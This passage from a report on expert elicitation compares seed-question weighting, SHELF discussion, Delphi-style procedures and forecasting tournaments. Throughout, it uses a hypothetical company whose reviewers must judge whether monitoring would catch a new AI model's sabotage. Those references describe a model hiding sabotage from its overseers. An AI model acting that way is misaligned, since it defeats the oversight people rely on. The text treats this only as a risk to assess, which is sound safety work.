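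The published scores combine seeds and targets, but the scoring formula can partly separate them. All the weight went to one portfolio manager. A score of 0.33 on 16 items means that three true values fell outside that manager's 90 per cent ranges, as does a score of 0.82 on 31 items. If the same manager had all the weight in both calculations, as seems likely, none of the 15 property rents fell outside the manager's ranges. The equally weighted pool's score dropped, whereas it would have risen if the property rents had fallen in its ranges in the expected proportions. Weighting by the seeds therefore selected a person who was well calibrated on the targets. This result is favourable, but it comes from one person in one market over one year, on targets that closely resembled the seeds.

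In the other study, nine traders estimated the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. The seed questions were also the target questions, so the weights did not have to carry over from one set of questions to another. Both pools were very well calibrated, at 0.95, and the performance-weighted pool was more informative. Yet the experts predicted the opening price no better than a simple forecast based on historical averages. A judge can therefore earn an excellent calibration score by knowing how much prices usually vary, without knowing anything more about tomorrow's price.

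The Montserrat forecasts provide more data but a weaker test. In *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, Aspinall (2013) compared 110 of the panel's probabilities with what happened at the volcano. The panel came closer to the outcome than an uninformed baseline forecast in 84 cases. It did so in 61 of the 75 forecasts about threats to life, and Aspinall attributes some of the failures to caution. The baseline may have been easy to beat. If it was 50 per cent, for example, anyone who gave low probabilities to rare events would have beaten it most of the time. Aspinall did not compare the panel with an equally weighted one, so the result is evidence for consulting volcanologists but does not show that weighting them improved the forecasts.

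One panel's answer was badly wrong. Around 2010, researchers believed they had found XMRV, a virus related to one in mice, in human patients. Experts on the virus answered 15 seeds and then estimated how common the infection was. Their weighted estimate was 1 in 126 people worldwide, within a range that extended to 1 in 452,300. Researchers later found that the virus had arisen in a laboratory and contaminated the samples, so the true figure was effectively zero. Seed scores could do little to prevent this error because the target question was based on the assumption that the infection existed. The imaginary company would have the same problem if all its reviewers accepted a false assumption about how a model would hide sabotage.

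With so few answers available, organisers mostly have to judge whether the seeds resemble the targets. Cooke and Goossens describe a good choice of seeds in a study of Dutch flood defences, where 17 experts estimated the ratio of predicted to measured water levels. The seeds concerned water levels about 2 metres above the baseline and the targets concerned levels more than 3.5 metres above it, so the experts were judging the same quantity under more extreme conditions. Their example of a bad choice is a study of space debris. The seeds were the numbers of tracked particles that had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, and the targets concerned the next ten years. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens call those seeds unsuccessful because the experts had no relevant knowledge.

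### Why some institutions decline or limit the weights

Some institutions reject performance weights because they want something other than the most accurate pool. US studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites follow a process named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which aims to represent the views of the whole scientific community. Under its 1997 guidance, an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if few scientists outside the panel share the outlier's opinion. Weights can therefore be unequal under this process, but they depend on how widely others share a view, which a seed test would not help to measure.

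Cooke and Goossens call this goal a census, and distinguish it from political consensus, in which each interested group gets its share of the weight, as on the nuclear panels. Their own goal is "rational consensus", in which the parties agree on a method before they know its result, and the method must include a check against facts. They ask whether an expert who was confidently wrong on every question with a known answer should have as much influence as one who was accurate and precise. The organisers of the foodborne disease study took the same position in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, where they sought accurate and informative estimates rather than a summary of what the experts as a group believed.

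Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A regulator that expects legal challenges from rival schools of seismologists may need to show that it heard all of them. But a census of expert opinion can reproduce an error that most of the field shares, and a decision maker can't use it to find out whether the majority is well calibrated.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on discussion instead of scores. Experts first write down their own judgments privately. They then compare their reasons with a facilitator's help and agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them. The discussion uses arguments that a weighted average leaves out, and the method works when there are no good seed questions. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance describes SHELF, Cooke's method and a version of Delphi, in which experts revise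 their answers after seeing anonymous summaries of the others' responses. It leaves the choice of method to those who run each study.

Cooke and Goossens object to making agreement the goal. They argue that scientists come to agree by doing science, and that a workshop cannot replace that process. Aspinall adds that formal scoring limits the influence of loud and opinionated people. He cites a 1999 review by Clemen and Winkler in which combining judgments mathematically, by simple methods, seemed to give better results than group interaction. However, that finding supports equal weights at least as much as performance weights.

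Other institutions accept the scores but limit their effect. On Montserrat, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Reducing the software's calibration power cut the ratio to 27, which Aspinall says stakeholders usually find more tolerable. In a British study of dam safety with 11 experts, the sponsors wanted a majority to keep some weight, so the analysts chose settings that gave weight to six. The results differed little from those of the fully optimised weights. These compromises probably protect against the instability of weights based on a few seed questions, but the analysts chose them to satisfy the participants, without estimating how well the scores would transfer.

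A decision maker can also reject expert estimates as evidence, however they are weighted. In a claim for reparations after the first Gulf War, six experts gave best estimates of the resulting deaths in Kuwait that ranged from 13 to 2,874. Weighting the experts equally gave an estimate of 82 deaths, with a 90 per cent range from 18 to 400. Weighting them by performance gave 35, with a range from 16 to 54. The United Nations commission that heard the claim rejected this form of evidence because it was "not actual data".

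The labor required is a further obstacle, since most of the Delft studies took between one and three person-months. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say that the ability to validate the results has driven almost all uses of the method. Yet Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights if the equally weighted pool is acceptably calibrated on the seeds. They also say that an analyst who cannot find relevant seeds cannot achieve rational consensus and should pursue one of the other goals. By that standard, a company that cannot find seeds resembling its safety question should not use the classical model.

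### Experts on AI risk

Recent studies of AI risk have mostly followed the Delphi tradition. In the largest, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part and 214 completed all three rounds. They estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumed practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. The study therefore selected experts by credentials, although the foodborne disease team had argued that seed scores predict an expert's performance better than publication records do. It may be possible to check some of the forecasts after five years, but at most one of the two scenarios will come about.

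Several studies of AI and cybercrime use a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). Experts make private estimates, discuss their differences and then estimate again. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and the experts need not agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) summarises the first round by its median, so that outliers have little effect. None of the four steps requires seed questions, so an outlier who is the best judge has to persuade the others, as the security engineer would in the imaginary company.

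The nearest thing to a seed in these studies is a benchmark task, a standard test problem for AI models. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve and asked them to estimate the probability that a criminal group with access to the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. The researchers repeated this with harder tasks to link benchmark results to real-world risk. The benchmark result is known, but the experts receive it as evidence instead of having to predict it, so it does not test their judgment.

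*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends this approach to whole risk models. For one model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten risk factors at each of five levels of AI capability. Each set contained a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Analysts could easily score such answers for calibration if they had the true values. But experts who already have 50 sets to complete may be reluctant to answer 15 test questions as well.

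Some of this literature uses calibration terms in another sense. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a "recalibration" process, based on the Delphi method, for assessors whose estimates differ widely. Structured discussion of evidence and assumptions is meant to reduce extreme variation. This may well remove misunderstandings, but it can also bring estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

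Suitable experts are also scarce. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* said that few people understand both AI development and the fields in which AI might do harm. They were interested in whether language models could stand in for human experts, an approach that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores, but some worried that the approach lacks empirical support. According to the workshop report, benchmarks comparing human and AI forecasters do not yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

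Benchmarks could supply real seeds if organisers used them differently. Before an AI company publishes a new model's results, an organiser could ask each expert to give a range for each benchmark score, and later do the same for trials that measure how much a model helps novices with a hacking task. The trials would be closer to the targets than the benchmark scores because they involve people using the model. They would still leave out how criminals choose their victims and how defenders respond, which the experts must also judge to estimate the damage from real attacks.

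## Controlled experiments on what identifies a good judge

In a 1988 experiment by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs, experts' scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their scores in their own field. This suggests that knowing the limits of one's knowledge is not a fully general habit. It also counts against testing judges on general knowledge, which could save an organiser a lot of work because the same questions would serve for every field.

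Cooke and Goossens argue that seeds from the right field must exist whenever expert judgment is appropriate. Experts are useful when scientists have theories and related measurements but cannot measure the quantity of interest itself. They aren't needed if it has already been measured, like the speed of light, and they can't help if no science covers the subject, like the wishes of a god. The organiser can turn the related measurements into seeds. This is a good argument that some seeds exist, but it doesn't show that they are close enough to the target. Experiments with known answers can help settle how close they need to be. They also let researchers compare seed scores with alternatives such as group discussion, reputation and confidence.

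### Weighting after discussion

*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) examined weighting and discussion together. The data came from a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 people, from self-taught specialists to intelligence analysts, each answered between 1 and 96 of 155 yes-or-no questions. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. The participants followed the IDEA procedure in groups of about ten, discussing their estimates online before revising them privately.

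Most participants had better Brier scores and gave narrower ranges after the discussion. No control group answered twice without a discussion, so a second look at the questions might by itself explain these changes. The people who commented most, and who shared and read the most material, had clearly better scores than the rest. The discussion may have helped them, or diligent people may be both better forecasters and more active in discussions. The dependence between group members' answers was effectively the same before and after the discussion, despite the common worry that discussion makes people's errors more alike and so reduces the benefit of averaging.

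The researchers grouped the best forecasters from one year together for the next, without telling them that the group was special. That group did better than the others in every year the researchers tried this, but the difference was not statistically significant in 2013–14, the year they report in most detail. They then used the classical model to weight the members of that year's top group. This improved the group's score slightly, but again not significantly, and the test was lenient because the group was scored on the same questions that had set the weights.

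The small gain from weighting is unsurprising, because weights help most when judges differ greatly and the researchers had already removed the weaker forecasters. The members had also seen one another's evidence before giving the answers that the researchers pooled. The result is weak evidence about how well weighting would work on an unselected panel whose members had not talked.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, tested the weights on unselected groups of specialists. They randomly divided 58 experts on the Great Barrier Reef into eight groups and emailed them 13 questions, such as how much of the coral at a particular reef the next survey would find bleached. These experts also followed the IDEA procedure. For each question, they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range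 contained the truth. The researchers scored the final answers when the monitoring data arrived. Earlier work had found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own level of confidence than when the organiser sets it. Even so, only 23 of the 58 experts (40 per cent) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. In the later Delft panels, about a quarter of the experts did.

With equal weights, the median combined score across the eight groups was 0.41. Optimised global weights raised it to 0.50 and optimised item weights to 0.60. The gain came from narrower distributions. Median statistical accuracy was 0.36 under all three methods, and in the median group the pooled 90 per cent ranges contained the truth on 11 of the 13 questions with either equal or optimised weights. Hemming and colleagues used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to score them, so the results probably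 overstate what weighting can do. For some groups, the best guesses from optimised weights were also less accurate than the median individual's. This could be because optimised weights often go to one or two people, which leaves few other judgements to offset their errors.

Two technical choices made more difference than the weights did. The first was how to average the experts' estimates. If one expert expects between 0 and 10 per cent of the coral to be bleached and another expects between 20 and 30, averaging the quantiles (here, the ends of their ranges) gives 10 to 20 per cent, which both consider unlikely. Averaging their whole distributions keeps both possibilities. In the reef study, averaging quantiles gave a median combined score of only 0.14. Switching to an equally weighted average of distributions improved the score by more than weighting the experts did afterwards.

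The second was how to handle zeros. The true answer to two of the questions was zero. The classical model's software requires an expert's quantiles to differ, so the researchers had replaced any zero in an expert's answer with a tiny positive number. On those two questions, an expert who gave zero as the lower limit was therefore marked as having missed the true answer. Correcting this raised the median accuracy of the equally weighted pool from 0.36 to more than 0.53. The imaginary company could have the same problem if its monitoring missed nothing in one of the ten exercises.

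### The classical model against SHELF

Discussion can also replace weighting, as it does in SHELF, where experts talk until they agree on one distribution. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) was the first paper to compare SHELF directly with the classical method, as part of planning a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Three consultants in neurology and neurophysiology answered ten seed questions about how common the disease is and how doctors diagnose it. Two of them had helped to write the trial's grant application. The consultants first answered alone, then met, saw everyone's answers without names and agreed on a joint answer to each question, still without knowing the correct answers.

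To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the other nine questions to set the classical weights for each question. They scored the results with three rules:

| | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Squared error of the median (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.64 | 34.9 | 18.8 |
| Classical model | 0.50 | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| Equal weights | 0.51 | 37.3 | 26.6 |
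| Expert 1 | 0.18 | 48.5 | 2,939.8 |
| Expert 2 | 0.19 | 45.9 | 26.9 |
| Expert 3 | 0.29 | 40.2 | 24.7 |

SHELF did best on the two rules that score the whole distribution, and the classical model did about as well as equal weights on them. The classical model had the most accurate medians, but that advantage is hard to interpret because the squared error combines questions about percentages with questions about the number of patients per 100,000. The researchers' printed formula for statistical accuracy bases the degrees of freedom on the number of seed questions instead of the number of bins, so the standard software might have produced different weights.

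The study had only three experts and ten questions, so it cannot show that SHELF is generally better. The experts also had a second chance to think about each question under SHELF but not under the classical model. On two questions where everyone had guessed too high, they moved closer to the truth in the meeting because they had thought more carefully about the time period in the question. A weighted average of their first answers could not have corrected this, because all three had made the same mistake. An organiser can get some of this benefit and still use weights by letting the judges discuss what each question means before they answer it privately.

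### Reputation, citations and confidence

Seed questions take time to write and answer, so most organisers would prefer to weight judges by something they already know about them. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) use the term "social expectation hypothesis" for the common belief that more experienced and more highly regarded experts give better advice. They asked experts to predict their own and their peers' performance on sets of questions. The experts' views of one another were consistent, but Burgman and colleagues found that the resulting ranks were a poor guide to who did well.

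The experts' opinions of themselves also matched their peers' opinions of them. On the 11-point scale used in *Expert Status and Performance*, the correlation between the two was 0.85 overall and ranged from 0.67 to 0.94 across the five groups. Experts and their peers probably agree because both judge expertise by things everyone can see, such as seniority, so their agreement does not confirm that their opinions are accurate.

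Hemming and colleagues report a similar result for the reef experts. Some individuals did better than their group's average, but years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings would not have identified them. The three neurology consultants rated their knowledge of the current diagnostic criteria for the disease at 5, 3.5 and 3 out of 5, but their scores on the seed questions ran in the opposite order. The consultant who rated their own general knowledge of the disease highest did have the best scores. With three people, either pattern could easily be chance.

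Citations at least don't depend on what the experts think of themselves. Williams and colleagues describe a 2008 test in which Cooke weighted experts by how many of their papers the other panel members had cited, and the classical model did better. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) mention the further criticism that weights based on citations often exclude people who have worked mainly in industry. In the imaginary company's panel, such weights would probably favour the professor over the security engineer, whatever either of them knew about monitoring.

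Confidence did not identify the more accurate judges either. Hanea and colleagues compared the width of people's ranges with their accuracy, using the 53 participants who had answered at least 20 questions. They found no correlation that was significant at the 5 per cent level, even with stricter minimums. A reviewer who gives narrow ranges is therefore not a safer choice than one who gives wide ranges. Item weights, however, depend on one person's narrow ranges being more accurate than the same person's wide ones, which this comparison between people did not test.

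Most of the people in these studies already had some claim to expertise, so the studies show that credentials or status are a poor way to rank people who have qualified for a panel. They might still be a good way to decide who qualifies. Accuracy on 13 questions is also partly luck, which makes any signal look weaker than it is. The same luck affects seed scores, and neither the reef study nor the forecasting study found that weighting by those scores made the pooled answers significantly more accurate. The case for seeds over reputation is that the results for past accuracy were at least in the expected direction, both in the selected forecasting groups and in Cooke's comparison with citations. Among the signals that are easy to collect, only the amount of work people put into the discussion was strongly linked to accuracy, and it would be easy to fake once people knew that it counted.

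### How close a seed has to be

General knowledge is too far from an expert's field to be useful, but seeds from within the field can also mislead. Williams and colleagues noticed that one consultant's answers differed greatly from the others' on the four of ten seeds that asked for a number of patients per 100,000. Using all ten seeds, the classical model gave this expert no weight and the other two 0.52 and 0.48. Without those four seeds, the same expert would have had the largest weight of the three, at 0.45. When the group discussed the four questions, the expert's views moved closer to the others', so the expert may have struggled with the scale rather than the medicine. All the target questions asked for probabilities, so the model may have excluded the best judge of them because of a weakness that did not matter there.

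A mismatch can also arise within a subject when the format is the same. Dong and colleagues asked eight people with at least five years of experience in the steel industry or steel research to estimate how steel and its raw materials flowed through the US economy in 2012. They used 9 seed questions, with answers from the US Geological Survey, and 23 target questions. One target was the share of pig iron that goes into basic oxygen furnaces, which turn it into steel. Seven experts said that most of it does. The eighth said less than half, which was apparently wrong, because data the researchers collected later showed that these furnaces were the main use.

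The eighth expert had the highest weight on the panel, 0.299. Equal weighting would have given each expert 0.125, so weighting by the seeds more than doubled the influence of the one person who was wrong, and the pooled estimate became much vaguer than the other seven answers justified. Dong and colleagues suspect that this expert knew some parts of the industry better than others. They suggest giving each expert a separate weight for each part, but every part would then need its own seeds. An organiser who can find only ten good seeds would have two or three for each part, which is too few to separate skill from luck.

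Good seeds are scarce even in well-studied fields. Scientists monitor the Great Barrier Reef closely, but Hemming and colleagues found it hard to write questions about its future whose answers would arrive within three to six months. Older data are easier to get, but experts who answer by email may find them, and this happened in another study by the same team. Organisers may therefore have to accept less relevant seeds. Hemming and colleagues say it would be useful to know how distant a seed can be before good performance on it stops predicting good performance on the target.

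These studies suggest a fairly strict working rule, though not a measured limit. A seed should come from the same part of the field as the target and require the same kind of answer on the same scale. The imaginary company's seeds are about the share of planted sabotage that the monitoring missed, while its target is the probability that an argument is sound. Under this rule, the company should instead ask reviewers for the probability that the new model's sabotage will escape the monitoring in a particular setting, and use seeds that require the same kind of probability for past exercises. It should also check that the reviewers agree on what counts as missed.

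The researchers could check every answer they scored in these experiments. They found the steel expert's mistake because they had data on where pig iron goes. The company would have no such data if its seed questions gave the security engineer the highest weight and the other four reviewers disagreed with the engineer about the new model. The engineer might be the only one who understood the danger, or might be making the same kind of mistake as the steel expert.

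## Forecasting tournaments: short-term accuracy and long-term judgment

The best-known forecasting tournament is the US intelligence competition that supplied Hanea and colleagues' data on discussion and weighting. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) sponsored it, and five university teams competed until 2015 to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test or a downgrade of Greek debt. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year.

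### How the Good Judgment Project selected superforecasters

The project recruited thousands of volunteers and ranked them by Brier score. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. After each season, the organisers named the top 2 per cent superforecasters and put them in elite teams for the next one.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 volunteers who took part in the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. Their average score was 0.30 on the project's scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, compared with 0.53 for someone who always spread the probability evenly over the possible answers. The researchers also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 each. The two groups still differed by about half a standard deviation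 on the remaining questions, over almost two years. A test as short as the classical model's can therefore find lasting differences between the best and worst forecasters in a large crowd, though perhaps not between two good judges.

Estimates differ on how stable forecasters' accuracy was from year to year. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites a correlation of 0.65 from a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's ranks in successive seasons. These figures may be lower partly because people were given the median score on any question they skipped. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen forecasters in one season will also be the better one in the next about 63 per cent of the time with a correlation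 of 0.4, and about 73 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.65.

More superforecasters kept their status than either correlation would predict. According to Kokotajlo, about 70 per cent kept it from one year to the next, whereas with a correlation of 0.65 alone, only about a quarter of the top 2 per cent would stay in that group. Working in elite teams probably explains much of the difference, since forecasters randomly assigned to ordinary teams were already more accurate than those who worked alone. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". A company that only gave its best reviewers more weight would benefit from discovering good reviewers without helping to create them.

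### What the track records added to the pooled forecast

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the project's most successful pooling rule. It averaged people's forecasts on the log-odds scale, giving less weight to old forecasts and more to people with better records or greater effort. It then usually pushed the result towards 0 or 100 per cent, because each person has only part of the evidence and the average can understate what the group knows. For example, an average of 70 per cent means odds of 7 to 3, and squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, or 84 per cent.

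This rule beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60 per cent. That figure overstates what accuracy weights can do, because it includes the effects of the other adjustments and of any differences between the two groups of people, and the tournament gives no clean estimate of the weights' effect alone. One expert also told Kokotajlo that later data made the success of the push towards certainty look like a fluke.

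Choosing who takes part may matter more than weighting them. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite evidence that forecasters' skill can matter more than the method of pooling their answers. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that prediction markets and polls were equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and recommends small, select crowds. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis of forecasts on the public site Metaculus, leans towards a large crowd over a few people with excellent records. Both findings can hold because the top 2 per cent of several thousand volunteers is still dozens of people, enough for many of their errors to cancel. The imaginary company has only five reviewers, and dropping three would lose it most of that benefit.

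### Track records and cognitive tests

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared several ways of predicting who would be accurate, mostly using 515 of the project's forecasters who had worked alone. They split each person's questions at random into two halves and measured accuracy on one half. The correlations below are with that accuracy:

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
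| Closeness to the crowd's forecast on the other half | 0.60 |
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning and number tests) | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | About 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was the best guide, and intelligence and knowledge added nothing to a model that already included accuracy and closeness to the crowd. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) also describes past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy. However, the figure of 0.74 comes from questions in the same period, so the lower correlations between seasons are a better guide to what an organiser can expect later. The volunteers were also cleverer than average, scoring 8.56 on a 12-point reasoning test compared with 7.07 for a sample of first-year university students, and a narrow range of ability makes any test of ability look less useful.

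Tests are most useful before people have a forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a short one, and Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that it predicts more than 60 per cent of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere. That would make it a better predictor than last season's rank in the Good Judgment Project. It would be a quick way to screen candidates for a panel, although it still predicts performance only on questions with answers.

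Calibration dominates the weights in the classical model, but Atanasov and Himmelstein found that it predicted forecasters' accuracy less well than discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Discrimination on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.57 with overall accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.36 for calibration. Most of these forecasters were already fairly well calibrated, and the best stood out by their discrimination. The result may not apply to Delft experts, few of whom are that well calibrated, but a company whose reviewers all pass a basic calibration test should probably rank them by discrimination.

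### From months to years

IARPA's questions were open for an average of 109 days. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, published in 2005, included forecasts up to five years ahead. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that short-term and long-term performance in that study correlated at 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. Performance inside and outside an expert's specialty correlated less strongly, at 0.39 and 0.31. This is the best evidence that forecasting skill carries over to longer horizons, and it suggests that skill carries over less well to a new subject than to a horizon a few years longer.

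But Kokotajlo notes that the experts' accuracy also fell towards chance as the horizon approached five years. Someone can still forecast better than others at that range and know very little. For events many decades away, such as a catastrophe caused by AI later this century, it is uncertain even who the better forecasters are.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The closest test of whether short-term accuracy is evidence of good long-term judgment is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Over four stages, they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and ranged from events due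 within a few years to humanity's survival.

The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. A track record that favoured one side would therefore have been valuable.

By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the questions. It summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's,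 so pooling helped far more than choosing the most accurate group would have.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology and underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities they gave to four AI results that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
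| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An organiser who cared only about AI might want to give the experts more weight on this evidence. However, all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are close to being a single result. Treated as one typical result, they favour the experts' forecasts by a little under 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if the four were independent. Foreseeing fast progress is also different from knowing whether it will lead to disaster.

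The institute then compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The effect of such a correlation on a pooled estimate is easy to calculate:

weighted average − simple average = r × c × s,

where r is the correlation between people's weights and their beliefs, c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and s is the standard deviation of the beliefs. Suppose that the estimates of some risk have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and that the weights vary as much as their own average, so c is 1. With a correlation of 0.05, weighting moves the pooled estimate by half a percentage point.

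Weighting the XPT's participants by short-term accuracy would hardly change their joint estimate of long-term risk, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views. Those views could be right or wrong. The calculation assumes that the weights are spread over many people. A method that gave one participant all the weight, as the classical model often does, could move the estimate a long way, in a direction that would depend on who happened to come first on 38 questions.

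The result weakens one argument for siding with superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred the superforecasters' lower estimates of catastrophic risk to the experts' for three reasons, one of which was "scant evidence" from track records. That evidence included a study in which superforecasters predicted the range of development programmes' effects better than academics did. The two groups have since scored almost equally on the XPT's own short-term questions.

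### Why the correlation might be close to zero

The XPT results can rule out a strong link between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs, but not a weak one. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a true correlation of that size could look like zero. Scores based on only 38 resolved questions also depend a good deal on luck, which weakens any observed correlation. If half of the variation in scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and belief would appear as 0.14.

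The participants also had a narrow range of skill. The organisers had chosen the superforecasters for their forecasting records and the experts for their knowledge, and a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Accuracy might predict beliefs about risk in a group that included both the participants and the public. But reviewers on a qualified panel will also have a narrow range of skill, so an organiser has little reason to expect accuracy to predict their beliefs.

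Slow-moving outcomes are probably the most important explanation. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or trends that continued, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Such questions cannot show which of two people is right about the distant future. Suppose one person puts the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year and another at 1 per cent. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, these amount to risks of about 7.5 and 54 per cent. Yet three years without a catastrophe should raise the odds that the first person is right by less than 3 per cent.

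Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when feedback is unlikely to embarrass them. But the same pattern would appear if the worried participants thought that current AI systems are fairly safe and that much more capable ones will not be. Short-term questions cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the worried participants would make ordinary short-term forecasts in either case.

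Better questions might help. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is a promising way to write seed questions because it starts from the target question and works backwards. The method still depends on the participants being right about which early signs matter.

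The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030, so the 2025 analysis remains the main evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to help decide how to weight people's longer-range forecasts. It describes extending track-record methods to long horizons as an open problem.

Much of the other recent work compares people with AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on ForecastBench, which continually compares the two, the median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd by October 2025, while superforecasters were still ahead of the AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes AI forecasters as close to the best humans and improving rapidly. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters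 Actually Said About ForecastBench* object that their baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024 and that the AI systems now answer different questions. These rankings are based on questions that have been answered, so they do not solve the XPT's problem.

### Scoring people before the answers arrive

An organiser who cannot wait for the answers can score judges against one another. Three methods do this, and one example shows how they differ. Suppose the imaginary company asks ten reviewers whether its monitoring would catch the new model's sabotage. The true answer is no, because the monitoring has a flaw. Seven reviewers do not know about the flaw and three do. Each reviewer gives a probability that the monitoring works, and predicts what share of the panel will answer yes:

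| | Seven reviewers unaware of the flaw | Three reviewers aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the monitoring works | 80% | 20% |
| Predicted share of yes answers | 90% | 80% |
| Squared distance from the panel's average (62%) | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Squared distance from the truth (0%) | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Proxy scoring treats the crowd's forecast as the answer and rewards people for being close to it. This worked well in the Good Judgment Project, as the correlation of 0.60 shows, because a good crowd is usually near the truth and people far from the crowd are usually far from the truth too. In the example, however, it penalizes the three better-informed reviewers more than five times as heavily as the others. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that such scores may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views.

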